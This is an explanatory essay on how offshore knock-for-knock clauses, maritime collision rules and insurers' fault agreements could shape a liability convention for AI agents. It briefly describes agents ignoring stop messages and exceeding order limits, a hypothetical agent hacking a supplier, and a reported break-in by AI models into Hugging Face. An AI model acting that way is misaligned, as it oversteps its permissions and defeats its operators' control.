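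Occidental settled with victims and their families for £66 million. It paid more than a Scottish court would have awarded because the families might otherwise have sued in Texas, where damages were likely to be higher. Its insurer then claimed against 24 contractors under their promises to cover injuries to their own workers.

The contractors replied that they had to pay only if they were at fault themselves. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, unanimously rejected this in February 2002. Each contractor had agreed to cover its own employees, whoever caused the accident. The only exception was for an accident caused by the oil company's sole negligence or wilful misconduct, and a contractor's employee was partly to blame for this one. The contractors also argued that Occidental had lost nothing, since its insurer had already paid. The judges held that the contractors were liable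 ahead of the insurer, which could therefore recover its money from them.

The judges accepted that the offshore practice had good commercial reasons, including cheaper insurance and fewer lawsuits. The clauses were designed to avoid litigation, but it took almost 14 years to settle who would bear the cost of Piper Alpha under them.

Careless drafting can make such a clause unenforceable. In another Piper Alpha case, *EE Caledonia v Orbit Valve*, the English Court of Appeal refused to enforce an indemnity because it mentioned neither negligence nor breach of statutory duty, and Occidental's side had been guilty of both. CMS therefore advises companies to name both. A convention for AI agents would need to do the same, at least if English law governed it.

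### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP had hired the rig from Transocean. Their contract made Transocean responsible for pollution that began at or above the water's surface, and BP responsible for the rest, even if Transocean had been negligent. Since the oil came from below the surface, Transocean asked BP to reimburse it for outsiders' claims.

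In the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012), dated 26 January, Judge Carl Barbier enforced only part of the indemnity:

| What Transocean might owe because of the spill | Would BP have to reimburse it? |
|---|---|
| Compensation to outsiders, if Transocean was negligent or strictly liable | Yes |
| Compensation to outsiders, if Transocean was grossly negligent | Yes |
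| Punitive damages | No |
| Civil penalties under the Clean Water Act | No |

Barbier did not decide whether Transocean had been grossly negligent. He refused to let it shift punitive damages and civil penalties to someone else because their main purpose is to punish and deter, and a company that didn't have to pay them would escape the punishment.

Five days after this order, which did not deal with fraud, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled in a separate dispute between BP and its cement contractor, Halliburton. BP accused Halliburton of concealing the results of cement tests. The court agreed that fraud could void an indemnity, because fraud involves intentional wrongdoing. But the facts were in dispute, so the court did not decide whether Halliburton had lost its indemnity.

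Barbier gave several reasons for upholding the indemnity despite possible gross negligence. Transocean had accepted serious risks, including the loss of its rig and injuries to its crew, so it still had reason to be careful. The companies had roughly equal bargaining power, and outsiders could still claim compensation, since the indemnity only changed who ultimately paid.

The last of these reasons does not apply to a waiver, which leaves the injured company without compensation. Barbier distinguished waivers from indemnities, citing earlier cases in which gross negligence had invalidated a waiver. His order therefore supports only the indemnity half of a typical knock-for-knock clause. If B had been grossly negligent, an American court following those cases could let A sue over its own losses despite the convention.

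English law makes a similar distinction, as the two excavator cases showed. Zulhafiz explains that, since *Farstad*, the waiver in a knock-for-knock clause may have to pass a reasonableness test. That is awkward for AI developers because their convention would mainly concern their own losses.

Barbier was a trial judge applying maritime law, and BP and Transocean settled their dispute in 2015. Other courts need not follow his ruling. But his reasons suggest that courts are more likely to uphold a convention if every signatory accepts real risks and none can dictate the terms.

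### Should gross negligence bring the claim back?

Many oil companies no longer want to leave this question to the courts. Since the Deepwater Horizon spill and the 2014 fall in oil prices, they have increasingly insisted on carve-outs, according to Kangisser and Grewal's *When “Skin in the Game” Meets Uninsurable Risk* (2026). These carve-outs remove a contractor's knock-for-knock protection if it causes a loss through gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The oil companies present this as a matter of accountability.

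Kangisser and Grewal, lawyers at Haynes Boone, object that a contractor could then owe far more than its contract was worth. The contractor usually has no insurance for damage to the oil company's platform, because the oil company was supposed to bear that risk. Standard liability policies generally exclude wilful misconduct and may exclude gross negligence too. Insurers often criticise the carve-outs for making the division of losses uncertain again.

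Much of the uncertainty comes from the term "gross negligence", which has no fixed definition in English civil law and is defined differently from contract to contract. Clifford Chance's *Reviewing knock for knock indemnities* (2015) describes the difference between gross and ordinary negligence as one of degree. After a large loss, the injured company has a strong reason to argue that the other side was grossly negligent.

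Suppose that, in the invented case, a carve-out let A claim in proportion to fault if B had been grossly negligent. A could at least argue that B was, because B's agent ignored a stop message and kept accepting orders above A's limit. If the argument succeeded, A would recover $450,000. With that much at stake, A and B could easily end up in the long dispute they signed the convention to avoid.

Kangisser and Grewal suggest limiting the carve-out to the conduct of senior staff, defining the terms objectively and capping what the contractor would owe. The focus on senior staff would suit AI agents well. An agent cannot be grossly negligent in law, but an executive could be, for example by approving the agent's release after it had repeatedly failed a test of whether it obeyed stop messages. The firms could argue about that decision without having to guess at the agent's reasoning.

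Wilful misconduct is a less controversial limit. The Piper Alpha contracts excluded it, and Transocean accepted that BP's indemnity did not cover it.

Insurers can also insist that the clause be fair to both sides. According to Clifford Chance, the Standard Club, a mutual insurer for shipowners, approves knock-for-knock clauses only if they don't expose its member to wider liabilities than the other party. In *Hold harmless clauses are not always mutual*, ITIC likewise advises the transport businesses it insures to seek balanced terms. Insurers could similarly help small AI firms by refusing to cover a convention that favoured the largest developers.

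### Waivers in space

US law has made a version of knock-for-knock compulsory for commercial space launches since 1988. A company with a launch licence and its customers and contractors must agree to waive claims against each other. If the company's rocket destroys a customer's satellite, the customer bears the loss. Each company also takes responsibility for injuries to its own employees. The waiver in the government's standard form doesn't cover wilful misconduct.

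The waivers come with protection for outsiders. The launch company must show that it can pay their claims, usually by buying insurance, up to the regulator's estimate of the largest loss that is reasonably likely. The law caps this requirement at $500 million. The government may cover some claims above the insured amount if Congress provides the money. AI developers could similarly make insurance for outsiders' losses a condition of joining the convention.

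Even in space launches, waivers don't always block claims for gross negligence. In 1990 a Martin Marietta rocket left an Intelsat satellite in a useless orbit, and space shuttle astronauts had to rescue it two years later. A US appeals court allowed Intelsat to pursue a claim for gross negligence despite the waivers.

The governments behind the International Space Station agreed to a similar waiver in 1998. Each must also get its contractors and the users of the station to accept the waiver. It does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property claims or claims by injured people and their families.

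The space station waiver applies only if the party that caused the damage and the party that suffered it were both taking part in the agreed space activities. A similar limit would be useful for AI agents. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test that Hugging Face was not part of. With such a limit, Hugging Face would have kept its right to sue even if both companies had signed a convention.

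### What A and B would pay

Suppose A and B have agreed to bear their own losses and divide outside losses by fault, and the haulier has recovered its $100,000.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Own losses | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of the haulier's loss | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| Total | $625,000 | $275,000 |

B was 75% at fault but bears less than a third of the $900,000. If the firms had split the full amount by fault, A would have paid $225,000 and B $675,000.

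These firms would also need a full inquiry into fault just to divide the haulier's $100,000, and the inquiry could easily cost more than it was worth. They could agree to split small outside losses equally, so that A would bear $650,000 and B $250,000. The Piper Alpha contracts used fault for some claims, but they capped what a contractor owed the oil company on that basis at £1 million per accident. BP and Transocean divided liability for pollution by its source, which avoided the question of fault altogether.

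A third option is to make each firm responsible for its own subcontractors, as many offshore contracts do. If A had hired the haulier, A would bear $700,000 and B $200,000. If B had hired it, A would bear $600,000 and B $300,000.

Knock-for-knock clauses cover losses from accidents and don't normally cancel the obligation to pay for goods, so the convention would first need to specify whether the orders above A's limit were binding.

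### Which terms would need new definitions?

**Property** is the most obvious one. Offshore, it means things like pumps, cranes and platforms. It isn't clear how much of Hugging Face's losses, from exposed datasets to the cost of rebuilding machines, would count as property damage. A company whose data has been copied still has the data, and an English court held in 2014 that a firm could not physically possess a database.

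A convention that used the offshore wording might not cover many of the losses that agents cause, and the firms would then have to argue about fault again. Listing the covered losses would be safer. These could include corrupted data, leaked secrets, stolen computing time, payments to the wrong account and the cost of an investigation. The list would also have to address data that a signatory stores for its customers, because the signatory cannot waive its customers' claims.

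**Group** may be even harder to define. A developer's affiliates and employees are easy to include. But if its group includes every operator that rents its model, the developer could become responsible for the losses of thousands of businesses it has never inspected. If the group excludes operators, each must sign separately or remain an outsider. The offshore deed takes the narrower approach. According to Chambers and Partners, a member's group often covers only the company, its affiliates and their employees, which makes it important that everyone else joins too.

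Parties can also disagree about which corporate affiliates are protected. Later in the supply vessel case, the tank-cleaning firm argued that it belonged to the charterer's group and shared its protection. The parent company had pledged its shares in the cleaning firm to a bank, and the bank's nominee appeared on the share register. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the cleaning firm was therefore no longer a subsidiary and had no protection. A public register of each signatory's group, including the operators and agents it covers, would avoid some of these disputes.

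**Consequential loss** is a familiar problem in offshore contracts, but it would matter more for software, where lost sales and downtime are often the largest costs. Clifford Chance recommends avoiding the term where possible, because lost profits can count as either direct or consequential loss. CMS suggests listing lost production, revenue and profit, whether they are direct or not.

The convention would also have to define which activities it covers. In one English case, a tug towing an oil rig ran out of fuel and left the rig behind to go and refuel, and the rig ran aground. The court still let the tug's owner rely on the knock-for-knock clause because the owner was still performing the contract, though badly. An AI agent that orders too many goods is arguably still doing its job, though badly. One that hacks a supplier to get a better price is harder to classify, so the signatories would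 need to decide in advance whether the waiver covers it.

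## How do maritime collision rules divide a loss?

Under knock-for-knock, B was 75% at fault but bore less than a third of the total loss. Shipowners whose vessels collide follow almost the opposite rule, under which each pays in proportion to its fault, even if a court has to spend days working out the proportions.

The rule comes from the *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules of Law* (1910) on collisions between vessels, a treaty that governments signed in Brussels on 23 September 1910. Britain enacted it in the *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911*, and most other maritime countries eventually followed. Unlike the offshore deed, the rule applies to shipowners who never signed an agreement.

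### What would A and B pay?

Articles 2 to 4 of the treaty allow four outcomes. If the collision was an accident, or nobody can establish the cause, each side bears its own loss. If only one ship was at fault, its owner pays for all the damage. If both were at fault, they share the damage in proportion to their faults, or equally if their faults were equal or the court can't establish the degree of each.

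The table shows how these rules would divide the loss in the invented case if the haulier were treated like the owner of cargo on one of the ships and both firms could pay.

| What the court finds | Firm A bears | Firm B bears | The haulier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident, or a cause still in doubt | $600,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Only B at fault | $0 | $900,000 | $0 |
| A 25% at fault, B 75% | $225,000 | $675,000 | $0 |
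| Both at fault, degrees unknown | $450,000 | $450,000 | $0 |

In the third row, B pays A a net $400,000 ($450,000 less $50,000), as it would if a court divided their losses under negligence law. The two firms also split the haulier's $100,000 in proportion to fault.

It matters a lot to A whether the cause is in doubt or only the degrees of fault. A court can divide the loss equally only after finding both sides at fault. If it can't establish the cause, the treaty leaves everyone to bear their own loss, which is the same result between the two firms as knock-for-knock. This could happen often with AI agents, because it may be impossible to reconstruct why they acted as they did.

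Under that result, B would pay $200,000 instead of $675,000. A fault rule copied directly from the treaty could therefore reward a careless firm for keeping poor records of what its agent did.

One remedy would be to presume that a firm without records was at fault. The treaty doesn't allow this for ships, because Article 6 abolished all legal presumptions of fault in collision cases. The United States never ratified the treaty and still presumes that a ship that broke a safety statute was at fault, unless its owner proves that the breach could not have contributed to the collision. AI developers could choose either approach, since the treaty doesn't cover them.

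Some of the treaty's less prominent rules would also be useful:

- **Time limits:** Owners have two years from the collision to sue, and one year from the date of payment to seek a contribution for death or injury claims. Two years may be too long for AI agents, since a developer could have retired the model by then.
- **Identification:** After a collision, each captain must help the other ship if it is safe to do so, and give the name of their own ship and its home port. Hugging Face had to wait five days after its disclosure to learn whose agent had broken in.
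- **Pilots:** A ship's owner is liable for a mistake by a pilot, even one whom the law required the ship to carry. Similarly, a convention could make an operator answer to other signatories for a model it rented, and leave the operator to recover the money from the developer.
- **Near misses:** The treaty applies even if the ships never touch, for example when one forces another onto rocks. Two agents can also cause a loss without dealing with each other directly.

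### What can outsiders recover?

The treaty treats damaged property differently from injured people. Someone hurt on board can claim full compensation from either ship at fault, and the shipowner who pays can recover a contribution from the other. But the owner of damaged cargo can recover from each ship only that ship's share of the loss.

Under the cargo rule, the haulier could claim $25,000 from A and $75,000 from B. If B were bankrupt, the haulier would get only $25,000. Under the injury rule, the haulier could claim the full $100,000 from A, and A would bear B's share if B couldn't pay.

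Under the treaty, cargo owners often fail to recover part of their loss, even when both shipowners are solvent. They have to claim that part from the ship carrying their goods, and standard shipping terms commonly excuse the carrier for its crew's navigation mistakes. Opposition from cargo owners was one reason the US Senate never approved the treaty, and a poor translation was another. In the United States, cargo owners can still recover their full loss from the other ship.

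In *The Collision Convention 1910*, Steven Rares, a former judge of the Federal Court of Australia, proposes abolishing the cargo rule everywhere. He presented an earlier version of the paper to an international maritime law conference in May 2025.

Governments could limit cargo owners' claims because they were making law. A and B can't limit the haulier's claim through a contract with each other. They could, however, copy the injury rule by promising that either of them would pay an outsider in full and divide the loss between themselves afterwards.

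### How do courts know what each ship should have done?

Dividing a loss by fault is much easier when everyone already knows the rules of conduct. At sea, these come from a separate treaty, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea 1972, or COLREGs. Sir Nigel Teare, a former English Admiralty (shipping) judge, explains in *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels* that whether a court finds a ship at fault depends on whether its crew followed these rules.

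Every ship must keep a proper lookout. When two powered ships in sight of each other are at risk of colliding, one of three rules normally applies:

- **Overtaking:** The ship coming up from behind keeps clear.
- **Meeting head-on:** Both ships turn to starboard (right), so that they pass on each other's port side.
- **Crossing:** The ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed.

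The regulations also tell crews what to do when they are unsure. An officer who doubts whether there is a risk of collision, or whether two ships are meeting head-on, must assume so. If the other ship's intentions are unclear, the officer sounds the whistle. If a ship that should give way doesn't, the other ship may act, and must act once the first ship can no longer avoid a collision alone.

Even these rules leave room for dispute. *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited* (Lord Justice Foxton, 2026) concerns a collision between two bulk carriers, Kiveli and Afina I, south of Greece in March 2021. When the risk of collision arose, their courses were about seven degrees from exactly opposite. Afina I turned to starboard, but late and without sounding its whistle. Kiveli edged to port and then, about two minutes before the collision, turned hard to port. The trial judge found Kiveli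 80% at fault and Afina I 20%.

Kiveli's owners argued that the ships had been crossing, in which case Afina I should have given way. The Court of Appeal heard the case in February 2026. Quadrant Chambers' *Head on or crossing situation* (2026), written by Afina I's lawyers, reports that the court decided the head-on rule can apply even if a ship can't see both of the other's sidelights, provided the masthead lights are roughly in line. The rule then applies "until the risk of collision has passed", as the title of a Penningtons Manches Cooper note puts it, so a ship can't escape its duty by changing course slightly at the last minute.

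Almost five years after the collision, the owners were still arguing about which rule applied, even though the trial judge had already said that he would have divided the fault 80:20 under either one.

### How do judges arrive at a percentage?

English judges consider how blameworthy each ship's faults were and how much those faults contributed to the loss. Teare notes that courts recognised the importance of blame only in the mid-1960s, more than 50 years after the 1911 Act.

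A summary of the Kiveli trial in the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, sets out the main principles for dividing a loss. One serious fault can outweigh several small ones. Creating a dangerous situation is usually worse than reacting badly to it, and a deliberate act may be worse than an oversight. Judges also separate a fault's contribution to the collision from its contribution to the damage, since a ship might do little to cause a collision but greatly increase the damage by going too fast.

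That distinction affected a case that Teare decided twice. In February 2015 the container ship Ever Smart was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates on the wrong side of the channel, and its captain had stopped keeping a lookout. It hit Alexandra 1, a loaded oil tanker moving slowly near the channel entrance while it waited for a pilot. Teare first put 80% of the fault on Ever Smart. The UK Supreme Court then held that the crossing rule had applied, so Alexandra 1 should have kept clear, and sent the case back to him.

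In his second judgment, from 2022, Teare found that Alexandra 1 had contributed more to the collision because it had failed to move away early. But Ever Smart was travelling at 12.4 knots and Alexandra 1 at 2.4, so Ever Smart had contributed far more to the damage. Ever Smart also had no excuse for failing to keep a lookout. Teare wrote that his mind had "wavered" between 75:25 and 70:30 before he settled on 70% for Ever Smart.

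The damage came to $9.3 million for Alexandra 1 and $2.5 million for Ever Smart. These figures show what each division was worth, before interest, legal costs and any cap on liability:

| Fault of Ever Smart and Alexandra 1 | Net payment to Alexandra 1's owners |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | $6.94 million |
| 75% and 25% | $6.35 million |
| 70% and 30% | $5.76 million |

So the five percentage points over which Teare wavered were worth $590,000. Hill Dickinson's *Nautical Challenge Ltd -v- Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited* notes that this was the fifth time the dispute had come before the courts. In the invented case, five points would move only $45,000 between A and B, and a second hearing could easily cost more. Their convention could discourage arguments over such small differences by allowing only a few divisions, such as 25%, 50% and 75%.

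The same method works for more than two parties. The CMI Database reports a collision among three ships in which the judge divided the fault 5:5:2. With that division, two firms would each bear $375,000 of a $900,000 loss, and the third would bear $150,000. HFW's *Navigating liability in collisions involving multiple ships* reports another three-ship case, with a division of 65%, 35% and nothing. The third ship had made minor mistakes, but they hadn't contributed to the collision. The same approach would protect a firm whose agent made a harmless error in a long chain of agents.

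Few collision cases now reach trial, and Teare suggested that this may be because ships carry electronic recorders. The Ever Smart case may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary dispute costs.

### Why did the United States stop splitting losses equally?

For 120 years, if both ships were at fault, American courts made each bear half of the total damage, whatever their shares of the blame. The Supreme Court adopted this rule in 1855, partly because England had the same rule and partly because the judges thought it would encourage both crews to be careful. Most historians trace the idea to a French sea code of about 1150.

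The Court abandoned the rule in a case with the same fault shares as A and B. One night in December 1968, the tanker Mary A. Whalen ran aground outside New York Harbor. The Coast Guard had failed to keep a warning light working, but the tanker's captain had also made a turn in the dark without working out where he was, although he had a radar, a chart and a searchlight. The trial court found the tanker 75% at fault and the Coast Guard 25%, but the rule required the government to pay half of the damage.

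Justice Stewart wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court in *United States v. Reliable Transfer Co., Inc.* (1975) that courts should divide damages in proportion to each party's fault. They should divide damages equally only if the parties were equally to blame or if nobody could fairly measure the difference in their fault.

He objected mainly that equal division was unfair whenever one side was much more to blame. A slightly careless ship with little damage might have to pay a large sum to a grossly negligent one. The Supreme Court had sometimes avoided such results by treating a grossly negligent party as solely at fault, but the other side then escaped all liability.

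Defenders of the old rule said judges would struggle to measure fault. Stewart replied that other maritime countries had done so for decades, and that a few hard cases didn't justify applying an unfair rule to every case. American courts already divided fault in maritime injury cases.

They also argued that an equal split made it easier to settle out of court. Stewart doubted this, because a party that was only slightly at fault had good reason to go to trial in the hope of paying nothing. He noted that fewer than 10% of the maritime injury cases that ended in the 1974 financial year had reached trial, even though they used proportional fault. Such cases can therefore settle, but we can't tell from that figure whether they settle as often as they would under an equal split.

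Stewart also thought proportional fault would encourage more care, because it most strongly deters the conduct most likely to harm others. Under the old rule, A and B would each have borne $450,000, which for B is $225,000 less than under proportional fault.

The case against equal division is weaker for small losses, which may not justify an inquiry into fault. It is also weaker between firms whose agents often deal with each other. Unlike two ships, which may collide only once, each firm would probably gain from the rule in some incidents and lose in others.

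### How do caps on liability work?

A small ship can do far more damage than it is worth, and the 1910 treaty left countries free to cap what its owner has to pay. Many now follow the Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC), first agreed in 1976. The cap generally rises with the size of the ship. Owners lose this protection only if they intended to cause the loss, or acted recklessly while knowing that such a loss would probably result. Ordinary carelessness, or even gross negligence by the crew, is usually not enough.

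Under the LLMC, courts subtract the two owners' claims from each other before applying the cap. If A and B had agreed to a $300,000 cap that worked the same way, B's net debt would fall from $400,000 to $300,000. Including their shares of the haulier's loss, A would bear $325,000 and B $575,000.

At sea, the same cap would normally also cover the haulier's claim, so the haulier and A would have to share the $300,000. A private convention can't bind an outsider, so its cap could apply only to claims between signatories.

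It is also unclear how to set a cap for an AI agent, which has no equivalent of tonnage. The cap could be based on the agent's spending limit, but an agent that can spend only $1,000 might still delete a database worth millions. A cap based on the systems and data the agent can reach would probably be closer to the possible damage, but much harder to calculate.

Caps make liability easier to insure, but they don't guarantee payment. An owner whose only ship has just sunk may have very little money. Rares proposes that outsiders should be able to sue the insurers of a wrecked, badly damaged or abandoned ship directly, up to the amount of the cap that would have applied before the collision. AI developers could do something similar by requiring every signatory to buy a policy that lets outsiders claim from the insurer, so that the haulier could still claim if B went bankrupt.

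### Who is responsible when software steers the ship?

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. The code took effect on 1 July but isn't mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

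Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), autonomous ships have no special privileges and should follow the same collision regulations as other ships. Each should have a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times but may work from an office on land. Several people can take turns as master during a voyage, but only one at a time, and that person must be able to override the software immediately. Investigators should also be able to trace the software to the firms that developed, deployed or operated it.

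The IMO's code for autonomous ships (the MASS Code) doesn't decide who pays after a collision. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz distinguishes the master's responsibility for running the ship from legal liability, which the code leaves open. He also warns of a "capability gap", in which the master is formally responsible but lacks the information or time to intervene.

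That gap could be much wider for trading agents. A ship's officer may have 20 minutes to avoid a collision, as Kiveli's did, whereas two agents could exchange hundreds of orders in that time. A convention could still require every firm to name a person who can shut down its agent, but it couldn't rely on that person to notice every problem.

### What rules of conduct would agents need?

No generally accepted equivalent of the COLREGs exists for AI agents from different firms, so an arbitrator would have to decide after each incident what a reasonable agent should have done. A convention for agents could use the COLREGs as a model, but it would be untested.

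The maritime rules work because each ship can predict what the other will do. When two ships meet head-on, both turn to starboard, and when their paths cross, one gives way while the other holds its course. A convention could also give buying and selling agents different duties. If a confirmation is late, the buyer's agent would have to wait instead of reordering, and the seller's agent would have to keep sending confirmations at its usual pace. That would have prevented the loop that filled a warehouse with unwanted stock.

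The convention would need to specify who can send a stop message, how quickly the other agent must respond and what happens to unfinished orders. It would also need a way to verify messages, or a competitor could use fake ones to halt a firm's trade. If nobody acknowledges the message, the sender should also stop its own agent from trading, much as a ship with the right of way must eventually act to avoid a collision.

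**When should an agent refuse repeated orders?** A seller's agent might have to refuse any order that would take the buyer's daily total above three times its normal amount, until a person at the buyer's firm confirmed it. An exact limit would avoid arguments like the one about whether the ships Kiveli and Afina I were meeting "nearly" head-on. But it would block some legitimate orders, such as those before a holiday, and the buyer's agent could stay below it by spreading unwanted orders over several days.

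Exact rules will therefore miss some dangers, so the COLREGs also require the ordinary precautions of good seamanship and allow a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Agents would need a similar general duty, for example to pause and contact a person when an exchange is clearly going wrong. Arbitrators would have to use judgement to apply it, so some disputes about fault would remain.

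The signatories would also have to decide whether breaking a rule is enough to put a firm at fault. They could treat a firm as at fault whenever its agent's breach of a rule contributed to the loss, whether or not its engineers had been careless. That would be much simpler to prove than negligence, but a careful firm would sometimes pay for an error it couldn't have foreseen.

The rules for agents would need frequent revision. The current COLREGs date from 1972 and have changed only modestly since, which is possible because ships still meet in much the same ways. Agents may find new ways to disrupt each other within months. Each incident should be judged by the version of the rules in force when it happened, so that no firm is at fault for breaking a rule that didn't yet exist.

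## How do insurers settle fault between themselves?

Many motor insurers have agreed on standing rules for who pays, because they meet the same competitors in thousands of small claims a year and a dented car door isn't worth a long court case. Two shipowners, by contrast, may spend years in court over one collision because millions of dollars can depend on the result.

### How does subrogation work?

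Suppose a driver's car needs $8,000 of repairs after another driver hits it. Her policy has a $500 deductible, the part of each loss that she pays herself, so her insurer pays $7,500. The insurer can then pursue the other driver for the $7,500, a right called subrogation that offshore contracts usually rule out. The other driver usually has insurance too, so the dispute ends up between two insurers.

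Subrogation stops the driver from collecting the same money twice and moves the cost to the side that caused the loss. But the insurer gets only the rights the driver had, so its claim shrinks or disappears if she was partly to blame or the deadline for suing has passed.

The effect of a convention depends on whether the developers or their insurers sign it. If developer A signs and gives up its right to sue developer B, A's insurer will normally have no claim against B either. A should therefore get its insurer's consent first, or it may breach its own policy. If only the insurers sign, A can still sue B for anything that A's policy didn't cover.

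### Why would an insurer give up a good claim?

Suppose customers of insurers X and Y have 1,000 collisions with each other in a year. Each collision does $5,000 of damage to each car, and one driver is always entirely at fault. X's customers cause 520 of the collisions and Y's cause 480.

If the insurers establish fault every time, X pays for both cars in 520 collisions, which costs it $5.2 million, and Y pays $4.8 million. If each insurer repairs its own customers' cars instead, each pays $5 million. This costs Y an extra $200,000, but if arguing about a collision costs each insurer $400, Y also saves $400,000 and is $200,000 better off overall. Arguing would be better for Y only if its customers caused fewer than 460 of the collisions.

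This is the motor insurers' version of knock-for-knock. Unlike the offshore clause, it is an agreement between insurers that the drivers don't sign, so a driver can still sue the other driver for her own $500 deductible or injury.

Drivers have long complained that the arrangement is unfair to the blameless driver. Her insurer pays for the repairs and never gets the money back, so it may record a claim against her. She may then lose her clean-record discount at renewal, even though the other driver hit her. The insurer's gains and losses roughly cancel out over a thousand collisions, but she may have only one, so her loss isn't offset.

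An AI firm could have the same complaint. If A and B each bore their own losses, A would have $600,000 on its record and B $200,000, and a customer or insurer looking only at those figures would think A's agents were more dangerous. The signatories could record the cause of each incident separately from who paid for it, but someone would then have to determine the cause.

Both sides are also more likely to save money under knock-for-knock if they cause similar amounts of damage. A developer whose agents rarely cause damage would lose money under such an agreement with a careless developer, unless the savings on disputes were very large.

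### Ontario's table of collisions

A fixed table lets insurers take fault into account without investigating it in depth. Ontario requires insurers to use one. The Government of Ontario's *Fault Determination Rules* (1990) list dozens of types of collision, many with a diagram, and assign each driver a percentage of the fault.

| What happened | Fault |
|---|---|
| One car runs into the back of another in the same lane | Rear driver 100%, front driver 0% |
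| One car overtakes another that is turning left at an intersection | Overtaking driver 75%, turning driver 25% |
| The same, but the car is turning left into a driveway | 50% each |
| Two cars collide at traffic lights, and nobody can establish who ran the red | 50% each |

The percentages for overtaking at an intersection happen to match A's and B's shares of fault. An insurer can look them up in a minute, whereas the inquiry into A and B might have taken months.

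Insurers must ignore the weather, road conditions, visibility and anything pedestrians did when they assign fault. A driver who slides on black ice into the car in front is 100% at fault, just as he would be if he had been looking at his phone.

Each driver's own insurer pays for the share of the car damage that, according to the table, wasn't that driver's fault. The table can also determine what one insurer owes another. An insurer that has paid benefits to an injured person can sometimes pass the cost to another insurer if the accident involved a motorcycle, a heavy commercial vehicle or certain other vehicles, according to the law firm McCague Borlack. The *Explanatory chart loss transfer forms* from FSRA, Ontario's insurance regulator, bases the repayment on the other driver's percentage in the table and excludes the first $2,000 of benefits.

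The rules also deal with cases that fit the table badly:

- **Two entries apply:** The insurer uses the one that puts less blame on its customer. But if one entry puts the customer 100% at fault and the other 0%, the answer is 50%.
- **No entry applies:** The insurer uses "the ordinary rules of law".
- **A driver faces a serious charge:** The ordinary rules also apply if police charge one driver with, for example, drunk driving or speeding by at least 16 km/h, and the table would put any blame on the other driver. A drunk driver therefore can't use the table to shift the cost to someone else.
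- **Several cars collide in a line:** Insurers treat each impact separately. If three moving cars run into each other, the middle driver is 50% at fault for hitting the first car, and the last driver is 100% at fault for hitting the middle one.

A convention could treat a chain of agents the same way, as a series of handovers, each between two firms. The arbitrator would check whether the output at each handover met an agreed standard.

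The phrase "the ordinary rules of law" is less clear than it sounds. In 2009 a driver north of Toronto turned left across oncoming traffic after another motorist waved him through. A motorcyclist swerved to avoid the car, fell and was hurt, but the two vehicles never touched. The motorcyclist's insurer, State Farm, paid his benefits and sought repayment from the car's insurer, Aviva. Both insurers agreed that the table didn't describe the accident.

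According to the law firm Miller Thomson, the arbitrator reasoned from the closest entry, which covers a car that turns left into another's path, and found the car driver 100% at fault. A judge then applied negligence law and split the fault equally because he thought the motorcyclist hadn't been alert. In 2015 the Ontario Court of Appeal restored the arbitrator's finding. It held that insurers must ignore weather, visibility and similar circumstances even when no entry fits, so they can't run a full negligence inquiry.

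The Court of Appeal also held that the judge should not have found the motorcyclist inattentive, since the arbitrator, who heard the evidence, had made no such finding. So the case doesn't show that a proper trial would have ended in an equal split. But a lawyer interviewed for Etienne's *Ontario appeal court restores arbitrator’s fault ruling* was sure that the table would sometimes produce a different result from negligence law. The court has accepted such differences, and once described the purpose of these repayments as "favouring expedition and economy over finite exactitude".

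Cars have been colliding in much the same ways for a century, and the table still did not cover this collision. A table for AI agents would at first leave out far more cases. It would need an explicit rule on whether an arbitrator should reason from the nearest entry or start again with a full inquiry.

### Flat payments in France and Italy

Two insurers that agree on who was at fault can still argue about the repair bill. French and Italian motor insurers have reduced that problem with agreements called IRSA and CARD. Under both, a driver's own insurer pays for the damage and then claims from the at-fault driver's insurer. In many smaller cases, it recovers a flat amount based on average costs instead of what it spent.

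If the flat amount is €2,000 and the repairs cost €1,700, the driver's insurer keeps €300. If they cost €2,500, it loses €500. The insurer therefore has a reason to find a cheaper garage, which it wouldn't have if the other insurer paid the whole bill.

Flat payments could work for small, common incidents between agents, such as duplicate bookings. They would not work for A's $600,000 loss unless A had many other losses of similar size to average it against.

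### Arbitration by other insurers' staff

American insurers mostly still decide disputes by fault, but they do it out of court. They send disputes to Arbitration Forums, a non-profit organisation they run. In its reference guide, Arbitration Forums (2025) traces the system to 1943, when claims managers in New York agreed to let a committee settle their arguments over car damage.

Arbitration Forums has more than 5,100 members, made up of insurers and self-insured companies, according to its *About Us* page. In 2025 they filed 1.1 million disputes for arbitration and made 2.3 million other subrogation demands. Together these claims were worth almost $27 billion, an average of just under $8,000 each.

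Members sign a separate agreement for each broad type of claim, such as damage to cars or buildings. After signing, they can't sue another signatory over a claim the agreement covers. They must arbitrate claims of up to $100,000 for damage to cars and other property, and claims of up to $250,000 over how to divide what they have paid to an outsider. Larger claims can go to arbitration if everyone consents. A member can leave with 60 days' notice, but it remains bound by the agreement in cases already under way.

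A case then proceeds in five steps:

1. The insurers try to settle.
2. If they fail, the one that wants money files its arguments and evidence online.
3. The other has 30 days to respond. If it doesn't, the case goes ahead anyway, but the first insurer still has to prove its claim.
4. One arbitrator decides. Either side can pay for a panel of three if at least $15,000 is at stake.
5. The losing insurer pays within 30 days.

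The evidence can include photographs, police reports, repair estimates and drivers' statements. Courtroom rules of evidence don't apply, so an arbitrator can accept an insurer's summary of what its customer said. The insurer making the claim only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true.

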